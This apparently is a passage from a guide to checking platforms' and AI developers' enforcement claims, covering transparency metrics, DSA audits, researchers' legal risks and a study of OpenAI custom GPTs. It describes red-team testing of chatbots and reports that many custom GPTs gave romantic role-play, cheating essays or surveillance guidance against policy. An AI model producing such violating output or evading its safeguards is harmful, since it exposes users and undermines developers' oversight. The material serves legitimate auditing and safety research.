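The sellers are a further source of error because they may be slow, dishonest or careless. On Instagram ads, the researchers received more than three times as many fake comments as they had ordered. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting manipulation, and the share of engagement that arrived within 72 hours fell from about 96% in 2024 to 76.5%, but slow sellers could also cause delays. The platform's defences are the likelier explanation if several sellers deliver on time everywhere except on that platform, while a failure by only one seller is probably due to the seller.

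TikTok was the only company to agree to discuss the results. It said its own tracking showed year-on-year improvement. The researchers then sent it a sample of the manipulated posts, and the fake engagement disappeared from those posts but stayed on the ones they had not sent. Whenever auditors report violations to a company, they can run the same test by randomly choosing some to withhold. If the company removes only the violations it was shown, it has responded to the auditor without improving its detection.

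## Checking the company's own figures

A company's own figures, such as the tracking TikTok cited in reply to the fake-engagement study, can cover every case it handled, which no outside test can do, but the company decides what to count. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), Google published the first transparency report in 2010, on government requests for user data. By 2018 and 2019, major platforms were also publishing detailed figures on how they enforced their rules.

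### What the usual measures hide

The simplest measure is the number of items removed. It rises when a company gets better at finding violations, but also when users commit more of them or when the company starts counting every copy of a post separately.

Companies also publish the share of removed items that they found before any user reported them. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break a rule:

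| What happened to the post | Posts |
|---|---|
| The company's software found it and the company removed it | 19,000 |
| A user reported it and the company removed it | 1,000 |
| Nobody found it | 80,000 |

The company removed 20,000 posts and found 19,000 of them itself, so it can truthfully report a rate of 95%. The calculation leaves out the violations the company missed, which were 80% of the total. The rate can rise as enforcement gets worse. If the company made its reporting form harder to find, and users' reports led to 500 removals instead of 1,000, the rate would rise to 97.4% while the share of violations missed rose to 80.5%.

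Prevalence comes closer to measuring what enforcement misses. The company takes a random sample of what users viewed, has reviewers label it and reports the share that broke the rules. Since the reviewers apply the company's own definitions, narrowing a definition lowers prevalence even if no posts are removed. A low prevalence can also mean many views of forbidden content, since 0.05% of ten billion views is five million.

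The share of appeals that users win is a rough guide to false positives. It leaves out users who had a good case but didn't appeal, and a company that rejects nearly all appeals will seem to make few mistakes.

EU rules now also require large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's standard format, which eight platforms published for July to December 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall, so its software missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for ordinary users' content and 0.15% recall.

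Accuracy is high because it counts every harmless post that the software correctly left alone. YouTube's figures imply that about 1.1% of the content broke its rules, so software that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. The recall figure is low enough to suggest that YouTube calculated it in an unusual way. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads. Unless a company labels a random sample, it can count only the violations it eventually noticed, so readers may learn little from such a figure about the ones it never found.

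### Four checks, in order

Before comparing numbers, an auditor should compare how they are defined, including the unit (posts, accounts, reports or actions), the rules, products and countries covered, and the base of each percentage.

A removal rate depends on which total it is a share of, as reports under Germany's network enforcement law, NetzDG, show. The law took full effect in January 2018 and made large social networks publish how they handled complaints about illegal content. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, tabulated the first reports, covering January to June 2018. YouTube removed 58,297 items, 93% of them within 24 hours. Those fast removals were 22% of the 241,827 items people had reported. The lower figure doesn't show that YouTube broke the law, because many of the complaints may have been unfounded.

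The next step is to compare both counts and rates across reporting periods. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 362 of the 1,704 items reported under the German law, or 21%. In the second half, it removed or blocked 369 posts after complaints about 1,048 offences, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The removal rate rose to 35% because people reported fewer posts, while the number Facebook removed stayed almost the same.

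The auditor can then compare figures that one company published under two legal regimes, or under a law and its own rules. In the German reports, Facebook listed 1,704 items and Twitter listed 264,818. *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the German justice ministry attributed Facebook's low figure to a complicated form that was hard to find. The German procedure was separate from the companies' ordinary ones, so complaints made through Facebook's usual reporting button might not appear in the German figures, and an auditor would have to look for them in Facebook's report on its own rules. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) concluded that the German reports were unsuitable as a basis for developing the law further.

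The last and best check is to compare the company's figure with a count that someone else keeps, such as a public body that receives the company's reports, but few enforcement figures can be checked this way.

### Two accounts of the same decisions

The DSA lets outsiders compare two sets of a platform's own figures. When a platform removes or restricts content, it must write a statement of reasons and send a copy "without undue delay" to the public DSA Transparency Database. The platform also publishes totals in its transparency report. Both sets describe the same decisions, so they should agree.

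*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X. For example, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

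Trujillo and colleagues repeated the comparison using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, after the EU had standardised the reports. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative, under their own terms of service.

| Platform | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
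| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

For content other than ads, YouTube's report contains about 175 times as many decisions as the database. Snapchat's figures differ in the opposite direction for decisions that followed a notice of illegal content, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report. Inconsistent labelling may explain part of Snapchat's gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the company sent the database only 2.45 million statements in total.

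X sends the database statements only about illegal content, and it labelled almost all of them as being about synthetic media. It also reported that it made nearly every decision without automation and on the same day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X sent almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay in sending statements was 30.9 days.

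These gaps can badly distort comparisons between platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. In the database for late 2025, the ratio was still about 280. In the companies' own reports it is between four and five, so most of the apparent difference came from what X chose to send to the database.

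Outsiders can spot some errors in a company's figures without a second source. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. X listed slightly more English-proficient moderators than moderators in total.

When the two sources disagree, outsiders can't tell which is right, or whether the cause is an error or a different way of counting. When they agree, as Facebook's roughly do, this shows only that the company's records are consistent. Outsiders wouldn't notice a decision that a company left out of both, and neither source includes violations that the company missed.

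### The audits that platforms pay for

Platforms commission and pay for the independent audits that the DSA requires every year. The auditors see internal data, so they can check a published figure against the records that produced it. Zornetta reports that Zalando's auditor applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got numbers that differed from the published ones. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about unsafe or illegal products. LinkedIn had documented the systems behind its report so poorly that its auditor could not reach a conclusion.

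Auditors give a separate opinion on each obligation. The EU's audit rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, allow opinions of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and let auditors decline to give one if they lack enough evidence. KPMG (2026), which carried out some of the audits, found that 72% of opinions were positive in the first year and 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%.

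The overall verdicts look much worse, with 18 of the 19 platforms receiving a negative result in the first year, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Both counts can be correct, because a platform that meets most of its obligations can still receive a negative result for failing a few. Only Wikipedia met every obligation that applied to it. The 18 negative results are also the auditors' best evidence against the suspicion that they approve whoever pays them.

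*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave the company negative opinions on its handling of risks to society. No other platform received a negative opinion on that subject. X declined to follow the recommendations, partly because the European Commission was already investigating it, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on any obligation under investigation.

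BDO was following the advice of an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. That is a reasonable concern, but an auditor could still say what its own evidence showed. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. As a result, auditors say least about the areas that most worry the regulator. In the first year, Facebook and Instagram each had 14 obligations without a verdict for this reason, and AliExpress had 19.

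The auditors' stronger complaint is about the standard. They must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning they positively confirm that a platform complied, but the EU never specified how to measure many of the obligations, so the audited company supplies the benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes some auditors' disclosure of these benchmarks as useful, because readers can then at least see whether the company set itself an easy test.

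Before the EU adopted the law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) proposed paying auditors from an industry-wide fund, rotating them every several years and separating auditing from consulting. The final law did not create the fund, but it bars firms from auditing a platform if they sold it other services in the previous 12 months, and it limits an auditor to ten consecutive years.

A more independent auditor might still have missed many problems. FTI, the harshest auditor in the first group, found that X met its duty to send statements to the database, although researchers had found X's data the most inconsistent there. FTI also found that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data, but the Commission later fined X partly over that access. Few auditors systematically compared the database with the transparency reports, although anyone can do so online.

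### Bans and appeals at AI developers

AI developers publish much less than social media platforms, but the same checks apply. Of these developers, Anthropic has published the longest series of figures, starting with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
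| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had expanded that description to include violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy. The later totals may therefore include people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

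The new wording applied to both periods, so it can't by itself explain the jump from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million. The increase could come from more users, a wave of automated sign-ups, better detection or a campaign against accounts in unsupported regions. Anthropic (2026) doesn't break the bans down by reason, so an outsider can't tell whether the company caught more dangerous misuse.

The appeal figures are just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake in 2026, or it may have judged their appeals more generously. If all 42,000 reversals were correct, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since somebody running thousands of spam accounts has little reason to appeal.

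OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no overall count of bans or appeals. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish separate figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, but outsiders can't use them to check a worldwide total. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, and includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction.

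OpenAI's EU figures cover all of 2025 and several products, including ChatGPT and its first video generator, Sora. The company's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions for one piece of content. The suspension figure is therefore higher than the number of users suspended. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the explanation.

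### Child-safety reports

American companies must report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which keeps its own count. OpenAI says it sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and NCMEC's data supports that figure. The New York Times used the data to publish a figure of 75,000 for the same period, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

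The number of reports OpenAI made rose to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI includes follow-up reports in this total and may report the same user or image more than once, so the figure is not a count of individual offenders or different images.

Anthropic's figures are harder to compare over time. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then switched to counting reports and sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. One report can contain several pieces of content. Anthropic also began using software that recognises new abuse images, whereas its earlier description mentioned only matching uploads against known ones. Some of the increase may therefore come from better detection. The three categories in its latest figures add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

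A company's total can match the outside record and still be misunderstood. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI", of which Amazon had sent 380,000. According to Pfefferkorn, Bloomberg later discovered that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned its training data for known abuse images, using a threshold so broad that it produced a high percentage of false positives. Before Bloomberg's discovery, newspapers and politicians had taken the 485,000 reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

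NCMEC's records can also show whether a company's reports were useful, which the company's own total cannot. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* names companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. They include Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

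### What outsiders have to take on trust

| Published figure | Who else could confirm it | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety reports | NCMEC | How much abuse material the company missed |
| Government requests for user data | The governments that sent them | The worldwide total, unless every government publishes its own |
| Accounts of disrupted misuse | Victims, or other companies that saw the same attackers | How the company chose its cases, and how many it left out |
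| Banned accounts | Nobody | The number, the reasons and the mistakes |
| Appeals | Individual users, for their own cases | The totals and the quality of the reviews |

Some developers publish accounts of misuse they have disrupted, such as Anthropic's report on what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Outsiders can corroborate such an account if it includes traces they can look for, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the names of their fake accounts. A confirmed case shows that the developer caught someone, but not what share of such attackers it catches. A developer that publishes more cases than its rivals may have more misuse or better detection, or may just publish a larger share of the cases it finds.

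Researchers could ask banned users to share their ban notices and the outcomes of their appeals, much as The Markup collected data from Facebook users. Most volunteers would be people who thought their ban was unfair, so researchers could document particular mistakes but not estimate how common they are.

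## Law, access and ethics

Auditors who work without a company's help often break its terms of service. Platforms commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and AI developers forbid many of the requests an auditor would need to make. Companies usually respond by closing the auditor's account, but they may also sue, and researchers in the United States long feared prosecution.

### Computer-crime law in the United States

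The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Prosecutors and companies have argued that people who break a website's terms lose their authorisation. Under that reading, a researcher who broke the terms by using a fake profile would be committing a crime.

Two rulings have weakened that argument. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the act. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that the search did not violate the act because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

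The Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too. Reading public pages is therefore safest for an auditor. Logging in under a false identity is riskier, and getting around a block after the company has told the auditor to stop is riskier still. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission.

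That ruling matters for volunteer panels like The Markup's. In June 2026, the same court heard a related case about Perplexity, an AI company whose bots shop on Amazon for customers against Amazon's wishes. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that the judges doubted the customers' permission was enough. Software that only copies a volunteer's screen does much less than a shopping bot, but a defeat for Perplexity would still give platforms a better argument against panels.

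The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites did not by itself warrant federal charges. The department can change that policy, and companies can still sue under the act.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X brought such a lawsuit in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had criticised how X handled hate speech and misinformation. X also sued for breach of contract, as Nayar explained for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. X accused CCDH of scraping the site and using a third-party tool, Brandwatch, to reach non-public data. According to Michigan Public (2024), X sought damages because advertisers had left after reading the findings,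 costing it tens of millions of dollars.

X's lawyer argued that it was "not up to CCDH to decide for everyone" when a higher cause justified scraping, Courthouse News reported. This concern is reasonable, because a platform can't let every group with good intentions copy its users' data. But Judge Charles Breyer pointed out that X had not mentioned security in its estimate of damages. He dismissed the suit in March 2024.

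The ruling may protect auditors less than it seems to, because X sought compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports. A company that claimed only the cost of investigating and blocking a scraper might have a better case. In a brief for the appeal, EFF (2024) asked for broader protection, arguing that California law should not let X enforce its scraping ban against public-interest research at all.

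The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026. One judge questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Even if X loses again, CCDH will have spent more than three years defending itself. Before they start, auditors should therefore find out who would pay for a lawyer and whether that would cover volunteers as well as staff.

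Outsiders should also check the law in other countries where the company could sue. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked X's Irish defamation suit against Media Matters, an American watchdog. Varona (2025) explains in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* that Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California.

### How platforms withdrew access

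A company can also stop an audit without going to court. Researchers at New York University, including Laura Edelson, asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanations for showing them. The copies showed how advertisers had targeted people, which Facebook's ad library did not. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop. In August 2021, it disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which also cut off their access to its data tools.

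Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that an FTC privacy order required the company to act. Facebook had good reason to be careful, because an academic's quiz app had earlier collected data on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never used the app, and the data had ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC imposed its order after that scandal.

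However, the defence was weak in this case. The people who had not agreed were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their ads. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The FTC then stated publicly that its order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Auditors can still learn from the episode not to rely entirely on accounts or tools that one company can shut off in a day.

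Other researchers lost access without doing anything to provoke it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how Twitter withdrew its free research tool for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. CrowdTangle had let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered academics and non-profit researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but excluded most news organisations.

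A taskforce in Britain concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The report's lead author, Boutopoulou, asks who will be able to check the protections for teenagers that Meta has agreed to introduce in the United States. Test accounts can show whether a time limit appears, but only Meta's data would show how many teenagers turn it off.

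### The European right to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to some of this data, with separate routes for public and non-public data. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, so an auditor can't use them to investigate every broken promise. The European Commission (2025) also requires researchers who want public data to disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and keep the data secure. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that for non-public data, a national regulator must vet the researchers and then request the data on their behalf. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most requests because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

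| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, view counts | Records of flagged content, results of internal experiments |
| Who can ask | Academics and qualifying non-profit researchers | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform, at first | The regulator where the platform is based |
| Progress | Varies widely between platforms | No request approved by mid-September 2026 |

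The second route opened on 29 October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but obtained no data. That month the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. Regulators had still approved no requests by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

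Applying for data is difficult partly because researchers have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. A study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each, and regulators may send an application back several times.

The platforms objected that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. This is a strong argument for private messages or one person's viewing history, which can identify somebody even without a name. It is less convincing for data that, as Bruns notes, the same platforms sell. Under the EU rules published on EUR-Lex, platforms can suggest safeguards, but the regulator decides which ones apply.

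The first route also affects scraping. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it objected partly to terms that stopped eligible researchers from scraping public data. A platform's ban on scraping may therefore be enforceable against an auditor in one country but breach the platform's legal duties in another.

Le Pochat and Edelson argued in an article republished by CEPA that journalists, campaign groups and the public need guaranteed access too. Wider access would let more people check a company's claims, but it would also make misuse harder to prevent. Ad archives are the easiest place to start because advertisers have already chosen to show their messages to strangers.

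In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The extra duties this brings apply four months later, so from about December 2026 researchers can in principle request data on how OpenAI handles systemic risks in ChatGPT. Experience with other platforms suggests that they will wait a long time for it.

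### American measures against foreign researchers

In December 2025, shortly after the EU fined X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They included Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, and Clare Melford, co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index, as Raymond reported for Reuters. The five also included a non-researcher, Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the DSA. The department also threatened to act against a larger group if they "do not reverse course", according to Courthouse News' *Feds face lawsuit over travel ban for foreign misinformation researchers*.

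The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, to which both groups belong, sued in March 2026 to challenge a wider policy announced in May 2025. Under that policy, researchers, fact-checkers and content-safety workers who are not US citizens can lose their visas or face deportation. The government replied that the policy concerned foreigners who help other governments censor Americans, and that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

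Testing whether a platform follows its own rules is different from urging a foreign regulator to make the platform delete Americans' posts. Some groups do both, which makes the difference harder to see, but the government's reason for the policy applies only to urging regulators. On 14 July, a federal judge suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that the coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints and for work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

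On 4 November, the court extended the suspension to a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's case record for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The institute, which represents the coalition, says the policy has led some researchers to cut back their work or stop speaking publicly. Until the case ends, teams with members who need American visas should get immigration advice before they publish anyone's name.

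### A safe harbour for testing AI

To check whether an AI developer enforces its usage policy, an auditor has to break the policy, and the developer can respond by closing the auditor's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes two voluntary commitments by developers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing in the public interest if the tester follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to close these testers' accounts.

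Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that a company must not decide at its "sole discretion" what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic did at the time. A company that makes this decision alone could withdraw protection from a tester whose results embarrassed it. Developers reasonably worry that a criminal who wants help with malware could claim to be a researcher. An independent body, such as a university, could check who the testers are and what they plan to do.

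Developers' terms have offered much less. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both banned users from bypassing their models' safeguards, though Anthropic exempted people it had authorised in advance. Both also ran programmes that paid testers for finding certain flaws, under conditions the companies set. OpenAI required confidentiality agreements for its programme on biological risks. These programmes can make models safer, but an auditor who needs the developer's permission to test or publish is not independent.

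A technical safe harbour can also spoil an enforcement audit. If the developer knows which accounts belong to researchers and exempts them from bans, auditors can't learn whether it would have banned an ordinary customer for the same behaviour. A better arrangement would let the developer ban the account without knowing whose it is, then give the auditor a quick appeal to an independent reviewer. The auditor could show good faith by depositing a dated test plan with that reviewer beforehand.

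### Deceiving people and exposing bystanders

Researchers normally ask people for consent before experimenting on them, but an auditor can't ask the moderators who will review a test ad, because companies may try harder when they expect a test. University ethics boards can approve deception if the risk is small and researchers can't answer the question without it. Newsrooms and campaign groups often have no such board, so they may need to ask an outsider to review their plans.

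The deception can harm moderators even if the public never sees the ads. A moderator may have to read a call for murder that an auditor submitted, and may face discipline for approving it. TikTok blamed a human moderator for its failures in South Africa. Auditors can reduce this harm by sending no more items than the calculation requires, choosing milder violations if they would test the same rule, and publishing nothing that identifies an employee.

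Some tests also involve paying people whose conduct the rule forbids. The NATO centre's researchers bought fake engagement, which gave that trade a little support. The purchases were probably justified because they were small and showed how well seven platforms enforced their rules. An auditor would need a much stronger reason to pay a service that makes fake nude images.

Bystanders need more protection than company staff because they have no part in the policy being tested. Auditors should send test messages only between their own accounts and keep test posts harmless. A volunteer who shares a feed may reveal posts by friends who never agreed to take part, so the software that collects the feed should delete those posts before they leave the volunteer's computer. Auditors who ask an AI model to write a threat or make a fake image can invent the victim instead of using a real person.

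### Illegal and dangerous material

An auditor who prompts an image model for child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the model produces it, however good the motive. Outsiders therefore can't safely test whether AI developers keep one of their most important promises, that their models won't produce such material. In November 2025, the British government proposed a law to let authorised organisations run these tests. The law would fill a serious gap in testing, but an organisation that needs the government's authorisation is less free than an ordinary outside auditor.

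Other dangerous output may be legal to possess but unwise to publish. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, the auditor needs to keep enough evidence to convince a sceptic without making the instructions public. The auditor can send the full record to a qualified expert and to the developer, and describe only the type of request and the expert's judgment in the public report.

### How long to give the company

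Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it, because publication could help attackers. An auditor who has found a new way to evade a filter has the same reason to wait. During that time, the company may also spot an error in the audit or explain what went wrong.

Delaying publication is harder to justify when advertisers or customers are already breaking the rule, because the public remains exposed to a danger that offenders know about. A company can also use the delay to remove only the examples it has seen, prepare a public relations campaign or threaten to sue. A week or two is usually enough for the company to check specific ads or accounts. If someone is in immediate danger, auditors should report it at once, even if this spoils the test.

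## Testing whether AI developers enforce their usage policies

An AI developer can enforce its usage policy at three points, and a test of one says little about the other two.

| Layer | What the developer does | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trains the model, or adds filters, to decline forbidden requests | Send requests and read the replies |
| App review | Checks products that customers build on the model | Look for published apps that break the rules |
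| Account action | Warns or bans customers who break the rules | Watch what happens to the auditor's own accounts |

Most outside tests measure refusals because an auditor can see a chatbot's reply within seconds. The reply doesn't show whether the developer will act against the customer. A developer may ban a customer an hour after the chatbot writes a phishing email for them. If the chatbot refuses, outsiders still don't learn what the developer would do about a customer who asked a hundred times.

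### Chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI reviews each custom GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, before it is published in the GPT Store. In the best-documented test of app review, *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) checked whether published GPTs still broke OpenAI's rules against romantic companions, academic dishonesty and compromising other people's privacy.

The researchers searched the store with five keywords for each rule, such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", and found 821 custom GPTs. They dropped 19 that had no description and 20 that ran into technical errors, which left 782.

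OpenAI's rules are short, so the researchers expanded each into a list of forbidden and permitted behaviour. For example, their list for the rule on romance forbade acting as a partner, romantic role-play, encouraging emotional dependence and sustained affectionate language, but permitted general dating advice. A language model, GPT-4o, then read each custom GPT's title and description and wrote questions based on them. The main test used five direct questions per GPT, with no role-play or cover story. The researchers had also tried indirect questions, but three of the researchers barely agreed on which replies broke the rules. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.83 for direct questions and 0.13 for indirect ones.

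OpenAI offered no other way to automate the test, so software typed the questions into ChatGPT's website, which broke OpenAI's terms. GPT-4o then acted as an AI judge, reading each reply and deciding whether it broke the rule. To check the judge, one researcher labelled 40 replies without seeing its decisions. The judge disagreed with the researcher about one of the 40, an accuracy of 0.975. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was also 0.975. This is a good result, but the sample was small, so the exact 95% interval for the judge's error rate runs from about 0.1% to 13%.

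Of the 782 custom GPTs, 459 (58.7%) gave at least one reply that the judge labelled a violation. The rate was 98.0% for the romantic group, about two-thirds for the academic group and 7.4% for the cybersecurity group. Popular and obscure GPTs had similar rates. The model fees for the whole evaluation were $10.06, so OpenAI could afford to run a similar one on its entire store.

The researchers searched for custom GPTs that were likely to violate OpenAI's policies, so the overall violation rate of 58.7% doesn't apply to custom GPTs in general, although OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* presents it that way. A search for GPTs that help with recipes and travel plans would almost certainly have given a much lower rate.

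### The same questions without the customisation

The researchers also asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, to see whether the custom GPTs behaved worse than the model they were built on. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of questions.

| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets, or 55.5%, and plain GPT-4 failed on 362, or 52.6%. Customisation probably raised the failure rate slightly, since a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The results for GPT-4o were nearly the same. The 58.7% is therefore mostly a finding about refusals, although the test appears to measure app review.

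This matters most for the academic group. One popular custom GPT advertised itself as a tool for searching and summarising documents, yet it wrote a complete university essay on request. Ordinary ChatGPT would do the same, and the person who built the tool may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's rule forbids using the platform for academic dishonesty, but a request for an essay doesn't prove that anybody will cheat. The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how the researchers read that rule.

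The romantic group is stronger evidence that app review failed. OpenAI bans custom GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, so whether a GPT breaks the rule depends on its purpose, and a search for "girlfriend" was enough to find GPTs that advertised that purpose. The 98% may still be somewhat too high, because the keywords also included "relationship" and "sex", which could have turned up advice tools that became affectionate only when a tester asked them to.

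Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting custom GPTs one at a time, which was impractical for hundreds. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store, including one that offered sexual guidance to teenagers. Some builders may have withdrawn their GPTs themselves. The researchers could have checked for this by leaving a random group of violating GPTs unreported for comparison.

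### When one bad reply is enough

The study classed a custom GPT as non-compliant if any of its five replies broke the rule. This is a fair way to test whether a GPT can break a rule, but it magnifies the judge's errors, because wrongly flagging one reply is enough to class a compliant GPT as non-compliant.

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant replies, and one flagged reply is enough to flag a chatbot, a ten-question audit will flag about 18% of fully compliant chatbots (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A five-question audit will flag 9.6%. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge tends to repeat the same mistake about the same chatbot, the audit will flag fewer compliant chatbots.

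False alarms can't explain the 98% for romantic GPTs, because the judge would have had to flag more than half of all compliant replies. The 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs is less certain. A false-alarm rate of just 1.5% would produce it even if every GPT had complied, and a check of 40 replies can't rule out a rate that low. The researchers describe a GPT that gave usable guidance on monitoring people, so some of the violations seem genuine, but the true share could be well below 7.4%.

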